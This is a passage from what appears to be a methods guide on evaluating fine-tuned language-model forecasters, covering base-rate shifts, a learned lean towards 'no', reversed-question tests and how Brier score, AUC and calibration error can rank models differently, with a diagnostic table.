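The lowered forecasts score better than the original ones on the first set and worse on the second, while the better-informed model scores better on both. A larger change in the base rate could make even this model score worse than the original, so the researcher should also compare AUCs, or recalibrate both models on some questions from the new set.

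Zhang and Stadie saw a model acquire such a habit. They planted outcomes in its training documents, 83% of them "no", and the model began to lean towards "no" in general. This barely affected its scores on questions from that period but worsened its scores on later ones.

Reversing the questions, as Pratt and colleagues did with PaLM 2, tests for this habit directly. Suppose the original model gives a tense discussion a 60% chance of an attack and, when asked the reverse, a 40% chance of ending without one. If fine-tuning has taught it that attacks are rarer than it thought, its answers might become 40% and 60%. If it has only learned to say "no" more often, both might fall, to 40% and 20%.

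Averaging the first answer with 100% minus the second removes a constant lean towards "yes" or "no". In the first case the forecast stays at 40%, so the gain is real, though it comes from a better overall forecast level and not from better discrimination. In the second case the average is (40% + 80%)/2 = 60%, which is the original forecast, so the gain disappears.

Fine-tuning can make answers to reversed questions less consistent, as it did for OpenForecaster. The answer format can also affect whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to more or less than 100%. In *Beyond Calibration*, a 2026 study of whether models' probabilities are consistent, Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities added up to 74% on average, while its stated probabilities added up to 105%. A researcher who changes the answer format along with the model could therefore mistake an effect of the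 format for an effect of fine-tuning.

### Reading the results

The metrics will not always rank forecasters the same way. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance produces a calibration error of zero. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The calibration error rises to about 0.01 because 20% of the favourites won, rather than the forecast 10%. But the Brier score improves from 0.0099 to 0.0085, and AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.98.

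The table lists the most common patterns, assuming that the differences are larger than chance would produce.

| New model compared with the original | Most likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score better, AUC unchanged | Better level or spread, with no better ranking | Whether recalibrating the original gives the same gain |
| Accuracy better, Brier score unchanged | Some forecasts crossed the threshold | Accuracy with a threshold chosen separately for each model |
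| AUC better, ECE worse | Better ranking, but poor probabilities | Brier score after recalibrating both |
| ECE better, AUC worse | Forecasts moved towards the base rate and lost information | Spread of the forecasts, and Brier score after recalibrating both |
| Brier score and AUC better, even after recalibration | Better discrimination or less random variation | Whether averaging several answers from each model removes the gain |
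| AUC better overall but not within any kind of question | The model learned which kinds usually resolve "yes" | A separate constant forecast for each kind |
| Brier score better here, worse at another base rate | The model learned the level of its training questions | AUC on both sets |
| Lower forecasts for both an event and its opposite | A general lean towards "no" | Brier score after averaging each pair of answers |
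| Gain appears only with search results | Better use of evidence, or leaked outcomes | The same test with pages saved before the outcome |
| Gain disappears on questions both models answered | Fewer unreadable answers | Failure rate of each model |
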